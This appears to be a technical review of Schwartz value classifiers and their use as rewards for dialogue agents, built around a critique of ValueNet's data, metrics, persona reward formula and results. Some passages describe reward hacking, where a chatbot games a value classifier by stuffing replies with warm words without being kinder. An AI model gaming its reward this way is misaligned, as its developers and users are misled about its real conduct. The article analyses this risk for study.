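# Classifiers of Schwartz's basic human values as rewards for dialogue agents

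## Schwartz's values, text classifiers and rewards

Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, from social psychology, divides human motivation into ten broad goals, or basic values, including security, achievement and benevolence. Researchers in natural language processing have recently trained value classifiers, programs that score a piece of text on each value. Some of these researchers also use the scores to train or steer a chatbot.

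Suppose a user tells a chatbot that her mother is in hospital and that she cannot get there before Friday. The bot says it is sorry and asks whether a neighbour could sit with her mother until then. A value classifier scores the reply 0.8 for benevolence, on a scale from -1 (the text goes against the value) to +1 (the text supports it). A training program then adjusts the bot's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make similar replies a little more probable. A curt reply that scored -0.3 would become less probable. After many thousands of rounds, the bot's replies should score higher on benevolence. They may also be kinder, but the procedure doesn't check that directly.

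The hospital exchange is imaginary, but the scale comes from a real system. In *VALUENET* (2021), Qiu, Zhao and colleagues built a classifier of this kind from 21,374 one-sentence descriptions of everyday situations and used its output as a reward for a dialogue model.

### The ten values and the circle

Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, defines a value as a goal that stays with a person across situations. He derives the basic values from three requirements of human survival: the biological needs of the individual, the need to coordinate with other people, and the survival and welfare of the group. Because everyone faces these requirements, he expects people everywhere to recognise the same values, and researchers have tested this in more than 80 countries. People differ in how much weight they give each value.

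| Higher-order group | Basic value | The goal in short | Refined values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Thinking and choosing for oneself | Thought; action |
| Openness to change | Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Same as the basic value |
| On the border of openness and self-enhancement | Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Same |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success by the standards of one's society | Same |
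| Self-enhancement | Power | Control over people and resources | Dominance; resources |
| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability, for oneself and for society | Personal; societal |
| Conservation | Conformity | Restraint from acts that upset others or break norms | Rules; interpersonal |
| Conservation | Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Same |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | The welfare of people close to oneself | Caring; dependability |
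| Self-transcendence | Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Concern; nature; tolerance |

The refined values in the table come to 17. Face (protecting one's public image) and humility bring the number to 19.

Benevolence is narrower in Schwartz's theory than in ordinary English. It covers care for family, friends and others one meets often, while care for people in general belongs to universalism. It is therefore debatable whether a chatbot that comforts a stranger shows benevolence, and a classifier that scores it as benevolent relies on an unstated assumption that it does.

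Schwartz arranges the values in a circle. One action can serve two neighbouring values, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. GESIS, a German social science institute that documents one of his questionnaires, gives power and achievement as an example of neighbours and power and universalism as opposites, since it is hard to dominate people and protect their welfare in the same act. The four higher-order groups form two axes across the circle, with openness to change opposite conservation and self-enhancement opposite self-transcendence. Researchers can test this arrangement by measuring how the values correlate with something else, such as religiosity. If religiosity correlates most strongly with tradition, its correlation with the other values should fall step by step in both directions around the circle, down to hedonism, and researchers usually find this pattern.

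The boundaries between the values are a matter of convenience. Schwartz compares the circle of values to the colour spectrum, which can be divided into any number of named colours. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) divided the circle into 19 values, partly for practical reasons, and tested the result on 6,059 people in 10 countries. In a study of Italy, Spain and Germany, for example, people who prized societal security tended to expect bad consequences from immigration, but personal security did not predict this expectation, a difference that a single security score would have obscured.

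The ten-value and 19-value versions do not map exactly onto each other. Humility lies between conservation and self-transcendence on the refined circle, but the older questionnaires count "humble" as part of tradition. Face lies between power and security. Qiu and colleagues put hedonism under self-enhancement, whereas GESIS reports that it is usually closer to openness to change. Anyone who merges datasets or collapses 19 labels into ten has to decide where to put such values, and these decisions affect the scores.

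### Measuring a value profile

Psychologists measure a person's value profile with questionnaires. In the Schwartz Value Survey, the oldest of the four instruments that Schwartz compares, respondents rate 57 abstract items such as "equality" or "wealth" from -1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). They first choose their most and least important values as anchors for rating the rest. In the later Portrait Values Questionnaires, respondents read short descriptions of people, such as someone for whom it is important to have a good time, and mark how much each person is like them. The European Social Survey used a version with 21 portraits from 2002 on. *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* (Sommer, Dorer and colleagues, 2025) describes the replacement for this version, which has 20 shorter, gender-neutral items and also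 covers the refined values.

To score the survey, the researcher averages the items for each value, then subtracts the respondent's mean over all items, a step psychologists call centring. If Ana rates benevolence 5 out of 6 and averages 5 on everything, while Ben rates benevolence 4 and averages 3, Ana's raw score is higher. But her centred score is 0 and Ben's is +1, so benevolence matters more to Ben, relative to his other values, than it does to Ana. Centring removes differences in how freely people give high ratings. It also has a theoretical basis. Borg and Bardi quote Schwartz as saying that behaviour depends on trade-offs between values, so researchers should measure the values' relative importance.

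Without the subtraction, most people's scores look fairly similar. In the 2012 round of the European Social Survey, with 54,673 respondents in 29 countries, the item on helping the people around one averaged 4.84 out of 6. The item on being rich averaged 3.10, still far from total indifference. Almost everyone holds almost every value to some degree, and people differ in which values they will give up for the sake of others. Detecting benevolence in a message therefore reveals much less than knowing how the writer ranks benevolence against other values. Similarly, someone who writes about money every day may value wealth highly or may be behind with the rent.

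### What a label records

Datasets also differ in what a label means. A label may mean that the text mentions a value, that it supports or opposes the value, that it reports the value as attained or thwarted, or that the speaker holds the value.

The weakest of these claims is that a text mentions a value. *SemEval-2023 Task 4* (Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest in which systems had to decide whether an argument "resorts to" a value. One example argues that social media is good because it fosters free speech, though it may make people less polite. Free speech (self-direction) is the reason given for the conclusion, while the loss of politeness (conformity) is treated as an acceptable drawback. A classifier that only detected mentions would flag both values without distinguishing their roles.

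A label can also have a polarity, a sign that shows whether the text supports or opposes a value. For ValueNet, Qiu and colleagues asked crowd workers whether a situation promotes a value (+1), hinders it (-1) or has no bearing on it (0). Texts that describe something bad in order to condemn it are harder to label. *MAVEN* (2026), which scores text and images on a different set of values, has an explicit rule that content violating a value counts as support for it if the text expresses opposition to that content.

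Attainment is easy to confuse with polarity. Touché's *Human Value Detection 2024* (2024), a later contest in the same series as Kiesel's, required systems to find the values in each sentence and decide whether the sentence presents them as attained or constrained. Webis (2024), the research group that hosts the contest, gives the example of a defence budget that "went out of control", which annotators label as power over resources, constrained. The sentence "burglars have made our street unsafe" reports security as constrained, but the writer obviously wants security, and under *MAVEN*'s rule the sentence would count in favour of security. In *ValuesML*, the paper on the data behind the contest, Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues (2026) explain that they included labels for attainment because politicians may present the same policy as securing freedom or as threatening safety.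 Their annotators could also mark a case as ambiguous. *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (2026) reports that the annotators highlighted the smallest part of a sentence that expresses a value before choosing a label.

The strongest claim is that the speaker holds the value. Questionnaires try to measure this, and calling a chatbot "benevolent" implies it. Qiu and colleagues make this claim when they present their classifier as a tool for profiling speakers, so that "I miss mom" implies a speaker who values benevolence. That is plausible for this sentence, but their crowd workers judged situations rather than speakers, and no speaker filled in a questionnaire to check the profile against. *Value FULCRA* (2023) uses wording closer to a questionnaire's. It has the language model GPT-4 label a chatbot's replies on a scale from "Opposed" to "Of supreme importance", which closely follows the end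 points of the Schwartz Value Survey. But GPT-4 has only one reply to judge from, whereas survey respondents weigh a value against everything else in their lives.

The difference matters when a label is used as a reward. Rewarding mention also rewards a reply that brings up kindness to sneer at it, and rewarding attainment rewards a reply for reporting good news. Polarity is probably closest to what a designer wants from a chatbot's replies, though it still describes the text and doesn't show what the bot would do in a harder case.

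### Training a classifier and measuring its errors

Developers usually start a value classifier with a language model such as BERT, which Google trained on a large body of text and which turns a sentence into a list of numbers. They add a small output layer that turns the list into a score, then train the classifier on labelled texts, adjusting its weights to bring its scores closer to the human labels. Qiu and colleagues run each text through the classifier ten times, each time with a marker naming a different value in front of it, and the ten results make up the text's value vector. The systems in Kiesel's contest decided yes or no for each of 20 categories, the 19 refined values and an added one for objectivity. In both cases, the developers test the classifier on labelled texts they held back from training, a tenth of the total in ValueNet.

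The obvious test score is accuracy, the share of correct decisions. It misleads when a value is rare. Imagine 1,000 sentences, of which 20 express humility and 200 express security, and a classifier with these results:

| | Humility | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences that express the value | 20 | 200 |
| Sentences that the classifier flags | 25 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 10 | 160 |
| Precision | 0.40 | 0.80 |
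| Recall | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| F1 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy | 97.5% | 92.0% |

Precision is the share of flags that are correct (10 of 25 for humility), and recall is the share of true cases that the classifier finds (10 of 20). F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and it is low if either is low. The classifier is much worse at humility than at security, but its accuracy on humility is higher because 965 of its 975 correct decisions there are sentences unrelated to humility that it correctly left unflagged. A program that never flags humility would be even more accurate, at 98.0%, but its recall and F1 would be zero. Even the best overall entry in Touché's 2024 contest had an F1 of 0.00 on humility.

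Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of the values, so humility counts as much as security. Here it is (0.44 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.62. Micro F1 pools all the decisions first, so the common value dominates and the result is 0.76. Kiesel and colleagues use a slight variant of macro F1. They average precision and recall over the values, then take the harmonic mean of the two averages, which makes almost no difference in this example.

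Scores for single labels also help to catch mistakes in a paper. In ValueNet's results, the most accurate model, BART, reaches 67% accuracy but has an F1 of 0.00 on negative labels. This is probably not another case of the humility problem, though it looks like one. The recall and accuracy figures of the other four models are consistent only if roughly half of the test items are negative, and a model that missed all of those could not get much beyond 50% accuracy. Misnumbered classes in BART's results would explain the zero better than a failure to detect opposition to a value.

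F1 also depends on a threshold. A yes-or-no classifier returns a score between 0 and 1, and the threshold is how high that score must be to count as a yes. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?*, raised macro F1 from 0.41 to 0.57 on one pair of broad value groups just by tuning this threshold. A reward often uses the score itself, so the classifier has to score better replies above worse ones over the whole range, which F1 does not measure.

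All these measures take the human labels as the truth, so it matters how far people agree on them. Raw agreement has the same weakness as accuracy. If two annotators each mark 20 of the 1,000 sentences as humility and have only 10 in common, they still agree on 98% of the sentences. By chance alone they would agree on 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98 = 96.08%. Kappa measures how much of the remaining room they fill:

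(0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) = 0.49

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa works with more than two annotators. Krippendorff's alpha does too, and it also allows for missing labels and can weight some disagreements more heavily than others. Qiu and colleagues report 64.9% raw agreement among ValueNet's workers and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.48.

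### From a score to a reward

A chatbot based on a language model gives every possible reply some probability, and draws one. In the language of reinforcement learning (training by reward) the bot is a policy. Policy-gradient methods change its weights so that the average reward of its replies goes up. The simplest of them is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992 and which Qiu and colleagues use. For each sampled reply the weights move in proportion to

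(R − b) × ∇ log π(reply | message)

Here π(reply | message) is the probability that the bot gives to the reply, and ∇ log π is the direction of weight change that raises that probability fastest. R is the reward and b is a baseline, usually the average reward of recent replies. With a baseline of 0.2, R − b is 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6 for the hospital reply from the opening example, which becomes more probable, and −0.3 − 0.2 = −0.5 for the curt one, which becomes less probable. The classifier contributes only a single number and its weights stay fixed, so any program that scores text can serve as a reward, but the bot gets no information about why a reply scored well.

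REINFORCE is noisy, and a single batch that scores well by chance can change the bot a lot. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2017, limits each update. It divides the probability of the sampled text under the new weights by its probability under the weights that produced it, and removes the incentive to change that probability further once the ratio leaves a narrow band, typically 0.8 to 1.2.

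Many small steps can still add up to a large distance, so designers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

R − β × log( π(reply | message) / π₀(reply | message) )

where π₀ is the bot before training and β sets the price of drift. If training has made a reply 20 times as probable as it used to be, the logarithm is about 3, and with β = 0.1 the penalty takes 0.3 off the reward. Averaged over the bot's replies, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are.

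One reason for the penalty is to preserve the original model's fluency, which a benevolence score does not reward. Another is that the classifier's scores are reliable only on texts similar to its training data, and ValueNet's descriptions average about twelve words. If the bot drifts far enough, the classifier will still score its output, even though nobody has tested the classifier on such text. Qiu and colleagues instead limit drift by alternating REINFORCE updates with ordinary training on human dialogue.

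Reward hacking, or gaming, means raising the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure, for example by packing replies with warm words. The bot need not intend to do this. Every classifier makes mistakes, scoring some texts too high and others too low. On a fixed set of texts these errors are only a nuisance, but training changes the texts. It rewards replies that the classifier overrates and makes them more probable, so errors in the bot's favour accumulate. A drift penalty slows this down but cannot target it, because it penalises a move towards kindness as much as an equally large move towards replies the classifier overrates.

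### Three ways to use the score

Designers seldom reward a high score on a single value in itself. Qiu and colleagues, for example, reward a reply for matching a persona, a few sentences that describe the character a bot should play. The classifier produces a value vector for each persona sentence and one for the reply, and the program multiplies them value by value and adds the products. Suppose "I like to ski" scores 0.8 on stimulation and zero on every other value. A reply about a weekend in deep snow that scores 0.7 on stimulation then gets 0.56 for that sentence. The hospital reply gets zero for it, despite its high benevolence score.

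A designer can also set a target vector and reward replies for being close to it, so a higher score does not always earn more reward. If the target for benevolence is 0.5, a reply that scores 0.9 loses more reward than one that scores 0.6. A questionnaire profile cannot be used directly as the target, because it ranks a person's priorities, while the classifier's scores describe a text.

The third use does not change the bot's weights. Developers can score the bot's replies to check which values it tends to express, as Yeste and Rosso suggest. They can also have the bot write, say, 16 candidate replies and send the one with the best score. This does not require training the bot and cannot ruin its grammar, since every candidate comes from the original model. But the classifier still makes mistakes, and the more candidates there are, the more likely it is that the winner was chosen because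 of a mistake.

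## ValueNet as a reward for chatbots with a persona

Qiu and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to build a value model into an emotionally intelligent dialogue system. In their example, a bot invites a man called Jerry for a beer, and he answers that this is tempting but bad for "our fitness". A bot that could infer values from text would infer that he prizes self-discipline and suggest something healthier next time. In their main experiment, the bot instead plays a character and earns a reward when its replies express the same values as the character's description. The reward comes from a classifier whose only training data on values was ValueNet, so any gaps in that dataset carry over into the reward.

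### Collecting and filtering the labels

ValueNet's 21,374 short descriptions come from Social-Chem-101, a larger corpus that Forbes and colleagues published in 2020 to catalogue everyday social norms. Many of the situations in that corpus were taken from advice columns and online forums, where people write about quarrels and misdeeds. A typical description is "Forcing my daughter to sleep in her own bed."

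Qiu and colleagues searched the corpus for keywords to find situations relevant to each value. They started with the words in Schwartz's definition of the value, which for benevolence include "helpful", "honest", "forgiving" and "loyal". They added words that Datamuse, an online word-finder, associates with these, and words that lie close to them in GloVe, a table that represents word meanings as lists of numbers. People checked the lists. The search reduced words to their stems, so "forgave" would also match "forgiving".

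Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, then judged the situations. They saw three solved examples and, throughout, the definition of one value, and answered "yes", "no" or "unrelated" for each situation. Two of the ten questions in each questionnaire were hidden checks, drawn from 100 situations on which two PhD students had agreed beforehand. Of the 681 workers, 443 passed. Four workers judged each situation, and Qiu and colleagues kept it only if at least three gave the same answer.

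Keyword search determines which examples of each value enter the data. A story about someone who drives four hours to mend a sister's boiler shows benevolence, but the search finds it only if it contains a word on the benevolence list. Items labelled "unrelated" to a value also contain one of its keywords. For power, one might be a sentence about a power cut. These items help train the classifier to look beyond the keyword, but the training data has few plain cases in which nothing in the sentence resembles the value, and a bot trained on the classifier's scores may learn to exploit the keywords.

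Because the items were found by keyword search, workers also judged each one against only one value. A situation found with a tradition keyword has a label for tradition and usually none for the other nine values. In a conversation, the classifier must score every sentence on all ten values, but for most of them its training data contains no comparable example. A search for tradition would be unlikely to find a sentence like "I like to ski", so nobody would have labelled it as unrelated to tradition. The classifier has to extrapolate, and it may rely on cues that helped it across all the values, such as whether a situation sounds pleasant or unpleasant.

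In one example that Qiu and colleagues plot, "I forgot how to be happy" scores low on all the values, although the sentence mainly concerns hedonism. They comment that the model predicts overall polarity well but still needs to distinguish better between the values.

The filter makes the labels look more consistent than people's judgements were. Qiu and colleagues kept only items on which at least three of the four workers agreed. Three of the six possible pairs of workers agree in a three-to-one split, but only two do in a two-to-two split, so the filter removed every item on which fewer than half the pairs agreed. The 64.9% raw agreement and kappa of 0.48 quoted earlier are for the labels before filtering.

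Dropping the items that workers disagreed on is a reasonable way to get clean training data, and Qiu and colleagues say they wanted to stay with commonly agreed attitudes, which they describe as those of English-speaking North America. But the filter removes the cases where a value classifier would be most interesting. If someone lies to her sister to spare her feelings, for example, some workers would call this benevolent and others would not, so the item would probably be dropped. Because Qiu and colleagues filtered the data before splitting it, the test set lacks such cases too, and the accuracy figures are for the easier part of the problem. A chatbot will produce contested sentences all the time, and the classifier will score each of them.

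### How well the classifier scores

Qiu and colleagues built their classifier on four pre-trained language models. BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa learn to predict the label as a number by minimising the squared error. BART instead chooses one of the three labels. To compute accuracy, Qiu and colleagues rounded each number to the nearest integer, so anything between -0.5 and 0.5 counts as "unrelated".

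Accuracy on the original dataset ranges from 55% for RoBERTa to 67% for BART, with BERT at 61%. fastText, a much simpler program that represents a text by averaging the vectors of its words, reached 58%. That is only three points below BERT, which can also use word order and context. Classifiers trained on ValueNet therefore probably learn mostly from individual words.

BERT's 61% accuracy is about 14 points higher than that of a program that always answered "no". About 47% of the test items are labelled "no", 34% "unrelated" and 19% "yes", according to a rough reconstruction from the recall and accuracy figures. The reconstruction leaves out BART's figures, which seem to have misnumbered classes.

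BERT's lead is uneven, as it finds 74% of the texts that hinder a value but only 39% of those that support one, and designers want to reward supportive replies. But rounding makes this look somewhat worse than it is. A model trained to minimise squared error gives less extreme scores when the label is uncertain. If a supportive reply scores 0.4, the score rounds to 0 and counts as a miss in the accuracy table, but the reply still receives a positive reward.

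The squared error is more relevant to a reward, because it uses the scores before rounding. BERT's average squared error is 0.39. Given the shares above, a program that returned the average label (about -0.28) for every text would have an error of about 0.58, so BERT's is only a third lower. The square root of 0.39 is about 0.62, so a typical mistake is roughly that large on a scale from -1 to 1.

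The results also differ widely between values. The table shows BERT's accuracy on each value, in per cent, for the three versions of the dataset that Qiu and colleagues released.

| Basic value | Original | Balanced | Augmented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 82 | 83 | 82 |
| Benevolence | 68 | 58 | 66 |
| Hedonism | 63 | 63 | 58 |
| Tradition | 60 | 61 | 64 |
| Stimulation | 58 | 53 | 49 |
| Achievement | 56 | 53 | 48 |
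| Security | 52 | 50 | 47 |
| Universalism | 51 | 50 | 42 |
| Self-direction | 45 | 42 | 48 |
| Power | 35 | 41 | 33 |

With three possible labels, random guessing would be right a third of the time, so the classifier is hardly better than chance on power. For a persona that loves being in charge, the power component of the reward is therefore mostly noise. The 82% for conformity is harder to interpret. It may mean that people express conformity in predictable words, or that most of the conformity situations are breaches of some norm, in which case the classifier could score well by nearly always answering "no".

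Benevolence is the largest group in the dataset. For the balanced version, Qiu and colleagues dropped some of its "no" and "unrelated" items, and accuracy on benevolence fell by ten points. For the augmented version, they brought back items on which the workers had disagreed and labelled them "unrelated". Arguably, this label shouldn't be read literally, because workers who disagree about whether the lie to the sister is kind all believe that kindness is relevant to it.

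The relabelling raises BERT's precision on supportive texts from 0.71 to 0.78 but lowers its recall from 0.39 to 0.28. This may suit a reward, because texts that the classifier overrates harm training more than texts that it misses. Qiu and colleagues do not specify which version they used as the reward for their chatbots.

All eleven figures reported for RoBERTa are the same, to the second decimal, on the original and the balanced data, although the other models' figures change. Someone probably copied the row by mistake, so it needs checking.

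### Matching replies to the character

The chatbot experiment uses Persona-Chat, a collection of almost 11,000 conversations between people who each played a character. Each character has a description of at least five sentences, such as "I like to ski" or "I have four children". A revised set of descriptions rephrases these sentences or makes them more general or more specific, so a bot can rely less on words that appear in both the description and the conversation.

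Qiu and colleagues compute one reward for a whole conversation, with a procedure they call Algorithm 1:

1. The classifier gives a value vector to every persona sentence and to every utterance of the bot.
2. For each utterance, the program computes the sum of products with every persona sentence, as in the earlier skiing example. The largest sum is the utterance's match score, r, and the persona sentence that produced it is the utterance's match.
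3. Each persona sentence gets a number γ, which is 1 plus the number of utterances matched to it.
4. An utterance with a positive r earns r to the power γ. The program adds up these earnings and divides by the number of persona sentences.

Suppose a character's persona has five sentences and the bot produces two utterances, each with a match score of 0.8. If one utterance matches the sentence about skiing and the other matches the sentence about children, γ is 2 for both sentences. Each utterance contributes 0.8² = 0.64, and the reward is 1.28 / 5 = 0.256. If both utterances match the skiing sentence, its γ is 3, so each contributes 0.8³ = 0.512 and the reward falls to 1.024 / 5 = 0.205.

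The exponent is meant to keep the bot from repeating the same fact about itself, but it only discourages repetition. At a match score of 0.8, the second remark about skiing still raises the total before division from 0.64 to 1.024, so it is rewarded more than a remark that matches nothing. The total keeps rising through the fourth remark, stays at 1.31 with the fifth and drops with the sixth.

The discount also gets weaker as the match gets closer. With a match score of 0.95, five remarks on one sentence get a total reward of 3.68, compared with 4.51 for five remarks on five different sentences. With a score of exactly 1 there is no difference, because 1 to any power is 1. Qiu and colleagues normalise the value vectors to keep r between -1 and 1, but don't specify how. If they divide each vector by its length, as is usual, a bot that repeats a persona sentence word for word gets a match of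 1 every time, and the exponent never reduces its reward.

Dividing by length would also amplify error. "I have a dog" has little bearing on any of the ten values, so its scores should all be close to zero and consist largely of error. Division by length would scale them up to the same size as the scores for "I like to ski".

Even with perfect scores, the procedure compares only values, not facts. This lets it link sentences that share no words. In Qiu and colleagues' example, "I plan to ski this weekend" and "Do you like skiing" should both match the persona sentence "I like venture". But a character described as having four children might say that she has no children and adores her nephews, and this reply could match her description well on benevolence even though it contradicts it.

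### The formula for negative matches

An utterance gets a negative match score if its best sum is below zero, which means that it clashes at least a little with every persona sentence. The printed formula covers this case too. In full, an utterance earns

sign(r) × |r|^(sign(r) × γ)

where sign(r) is +1 for a positive r and -1 for a negative one. For positive scores this is simply r to the power γ. For negative scores the exponent becomes negative, and the result is strange. The table shows the earnings for γ = 2, together with an alternative explained below.

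| Match score r | Printed formula | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| -0.1 | -100 | -0.32 |
| -0.5 | -4 | -0.71 |
| -0.9 | -1.23 | -0.95 |

The penalty for a slight clash is about 80 times the penalty for a severe one. If an utterance's score drops from 0.1 to -0.1, a change well within the classifier's usual error, it receives 100 fewer points. In a conversation with a five-sentence persona, a single utterance at -0.1 lowers the reward by 20, while five perfect utterances would add only 1. Once an utterance has a negative score, the bot can improve its reward by clashing more.

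A higher γ should lower the reward for positive scores and increase the penalty for negative ones, so that a bot that keeps clashing with the same sentence is penalized more each time. The minus sign in the exponent makes the penalty increase. Without it, the penalty for a score of -0.9 would shrink from 0.81 to 0.73 as γ went from 2 to 3, whereas with it the penalty grows from 1.23 to 1.37. However, the minus sign also makes the penalty huge for negative scores close to zero.

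A small change to the notation would solve this. If the exponent were γ to the power of sign(r) instead of γ times sign(r), it would be 2 for positive scores and 1/2 for negative ones. The alternative column shows the result. Severe clashes now receive larger penalties than slight ones, repetition still increases the penalty, and no utterance can lose more than 1.

The formula is therefore probably a misprint of something like this alternative, and the experimental results also suggest this. Qiu and colleagues trained each model five times, and the standard deviations were about 0.1 or less on every measure. Occasional rewards of -20 in batches of eight should have made training much less steady, unless negative matches were very rare. Only the training code could show which formula was used. If it was the printed one, the flaw is real, and anyone who implements the reward from the paper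 will reproduce it.

### Results on Persona-Chat

Qiu and colleagues tested the reward on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and on DialoGPT, a version of GPT-2 that Microsoft trained on Reddit conversations. They first trained each model to imitate the human replies in Persona-Chat, then alternated between imitation and reinforcement learning. The imitation training took about an hour on four graphics processors, and the reinforcement learning took about half an hour.

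They report three measures. Hits@1 is the percentage of cases in which the model ranks the real human reply above a set of wrong ones. Perplexity is lower, and therefore better, when the model assigns the human reply a higher probability. F1 here measures how many words the bot's reply shares with the human one, not how well values are classified. P²Bot, in the first row, held the previous record.

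| Model | Hits@1, original personas | Perplexity, original | F1, original | Hits@1, revised personas | Perplexity, revised | F1, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P²Bot | – | 15.12 | 19.77 | – | 18.89 | 19.08 |
| GPT-2 | 14.51 | 17.23 | 18.74 | 10.31 | 20.64 | 18.29 |
| GPT-2 with value reward | 16.44 | 16.83 | 18.76 | 12.19 | 19.98 | 17.88 |
| DialoGPT | 20.20 | 14.38 | 20.16 | 15.80 | 17.35 | 19.08 |
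| DialoGPT with value reward | 20.97 | 13.84 | 20.22 | 18.83 | 17.01 | 19.79 |

Hits@1 and perplexity improve in every comparison, by much more than they vary between runs. The largest gain is a three-point rise in Hits@1 for DialoGPT on revised personas.

The value reward clearly improves F1 in only one of four comparisons, although Qiu and colleagues report a significant boost on all the metrics. On revised personas, DialoGPT's F1 rises from 19.08 to 19.79, but GPT-2's falls from 18.29 to 17.88, a drop about eight times the standard deviation between runs. On original personas, F1 rises by 0.02 for GPT-2 and 0.06 for DialoGPT, changes too small to be meaningful.

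The small fall in F1 matters more than a single result usually would, because F1 is the only one of the three measures based on the bot's own replies. Hits@1 and perplexity are based on the probabilities that the model gives to human replies, so if the reward had taught the bot to fill its replies with value-laden phrases, they might not reveal it. The fall in F1 doesn't prove that this happened, but it leaves the possibility open.

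The published abstract also claims state-of-the-art performance on Persona-Chat. Most of that performance comes from DialoGPT. Even without a value reward, it has a lower perplexity than P²Bot on both sets of personas, and its F1 is higher on the original personas and equal on the revised ones. Adding the reward improves the results further.

It is unclear whether the improvement has anything to do with values. The people who wrote the Persona-Chat conversations were told to play their characters, so they often talked about what was in the characters' descriptions. Any reward that makes a bot stay closer to its persona should therefore help it predict what they said. A general measure of sentence similarity might help just as much. Qiu and colleagues compare the value reward only with no reward, so their results cannot show whether it helps because it captures values or because it keeps the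 bot closer to its persona.

If value scores capture something beyond wording, the reward should help more with the revised personas, which share fewer words with the replies. For DialoGPT, the reward raises Hits@1 by 3.0 points on revised personas and 0.8 on original ones, but for GPT-2 it raises Hits@1 by 1.9 points on both. Two models are too few to tell which pattern is typical.

None of the measures shows whether the trained bot expresses its character's values better. To test this, people could read the bot's replies and guess which values the character holds, or a second classifier trained on other data could score the replies. Qiu and colleagues report neither test, nor the average reward before and after training. The experiment shows that a reward from a fairly inaccurate value classifier can be added to ordinary training without making the bot worse at predicting human replies,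 and usually makes it a little better.

### Value scores as input for recognising emotions

Qiu and colleagues also used the classifier without any reward, to help recognise emotions in EmpatheticDialogues. In each of its 25,000 conversations, one speaker describes an emotional situation, and the task is to recognise which of 32 emotions the speaker felt. Attaching the ten value scores to BERT's representation of the situation raised accuracy from 42.9% to 45.7%. With DistilBERT, accuracy rose from 41.8% to 44.0%.

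They then put the predicted emotion in front of the dialogue model's input, as in "proud I finally got promoted!". This lowered DialoGPT's perplexity from 13.48 to 12.32, and to 12.12 when the value scores were also used to predict the emotion. For the older GPT model, perplexity fell from 14.74 to 14.46 without the value scores and to 14.01 with them.

The value scores clearly contain information that helps in recognising emotions, but this may be only polarity, meaning whether a situation is good or bad for the speaker. A classifier that had learned only polarity from ValueNet would still help to distinguish pride from grief. A comparison with an ordinary sentiment classifier, which rates texts as positive or negative, would show how much the ten separate values add.

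### Choosing what a game character does

A related paper, *Towards Socially Intelligent Agents with Mental State Transition and Human Value* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), uses LIGHT, a dataset from a fantasy text-adventure game in which people play characters such as knights and merchants. The agent has to predict what a character will say, do or feel next. One part of the system uses the dialogue and events to update a graph of the character's state of mind, including the places and objects around it. The other part, a value model trained on ValueNet, is meant to make the agent's decisions fit the character's priorities. Later researchers have also used a detector trained on ValueNet to steer replies without retraining the bot.

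The 2021 preprint of the same work, *Towards Socially Intelligent Agents with Mental State Transition and Human Utility*, has "utility" in its title where the published version has "value". The ValueNet paper calls its numerical labels "utility" because people who hold a value should find actions that score higher on it more desirable. The same score should therefore matter more to a character who prizes the value than to one who is indifferent to it.

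Qiu and colleagues report state-of-the-art results on LIGHT for predicting dialogue, actions and emotions. As with Persona-Chat, a prediction counts as correct if it matches what the human player did. If a good-natured player has an evil wizard help a lost child, an agent that stays true to the wizard's values is therefore marked wrong. The paper also presents a few selected cases in which the value model helps an agent to decide according to its priorities, but these don't show how often that happens.

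## The ValueEval shared tasks on detecting values in arguments and news

Qiu and colleagues tested their value classifier only on their own data, so its accuracy is hard to compare with that of other systems. A shared task avoids this problem because the organisers give every team the same labelled training texts, keep the test labels secret and score all predictions the same way. Two shared tasks called ValueEval, held in 2023 and 2024, have become the usual benchmark for value classifiers. Neither involved a chatbot or a reward, but a value reward depends on its classifier, and the results show how good classifiers get when many teams compete.

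### Arguments labelled for 54 values

The data for the 2023 task is based on Webis-ArgValues-22, a collection of 5,270 short arguments that several of the organisers had published the year before. Each argument has a premise, a conclusion and a stance, which is whether the premise supports or opposes the conclusion. One argument opposes the conclusion "We should ban whaling" with the premise that whaling is part of many cultures, and its value labels are tradition and interpersonal conformity.

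About 95% of these arguments came from the United States, and the collection was small for training a classifier on so many values. In *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments*, Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues (2024) expanded it to 9,324 arguments. They annotated 4,780 new ones and dropped several hundred old ones, mostly because the same conclusions appear in the new test set. Most of the 8,865 arguments in the main part of the dataset come from an IBM collection in which crowd workers argued for and against 71 controversial topics. The rest come from a European Union consultation website and an Indian site that collects debating points. A supplementary part has 459 arguments from other sources, for testing how well systems handle unfamiliar material.

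Three crowd workers answered yes or no to whether each argument draws on each of 54 narrow values, such as "be forgiving" or "have good health". They gave 774,360 answers for the new arguments alone. Agreement among the workers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.41. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues combined the answers into one set of labels using MACE, a program that estimates how reliable each worker is and gives more weight to the reliable ones. A coauthor who is an expert on values then reviewed 727 arguments on which the workers had disagreed.

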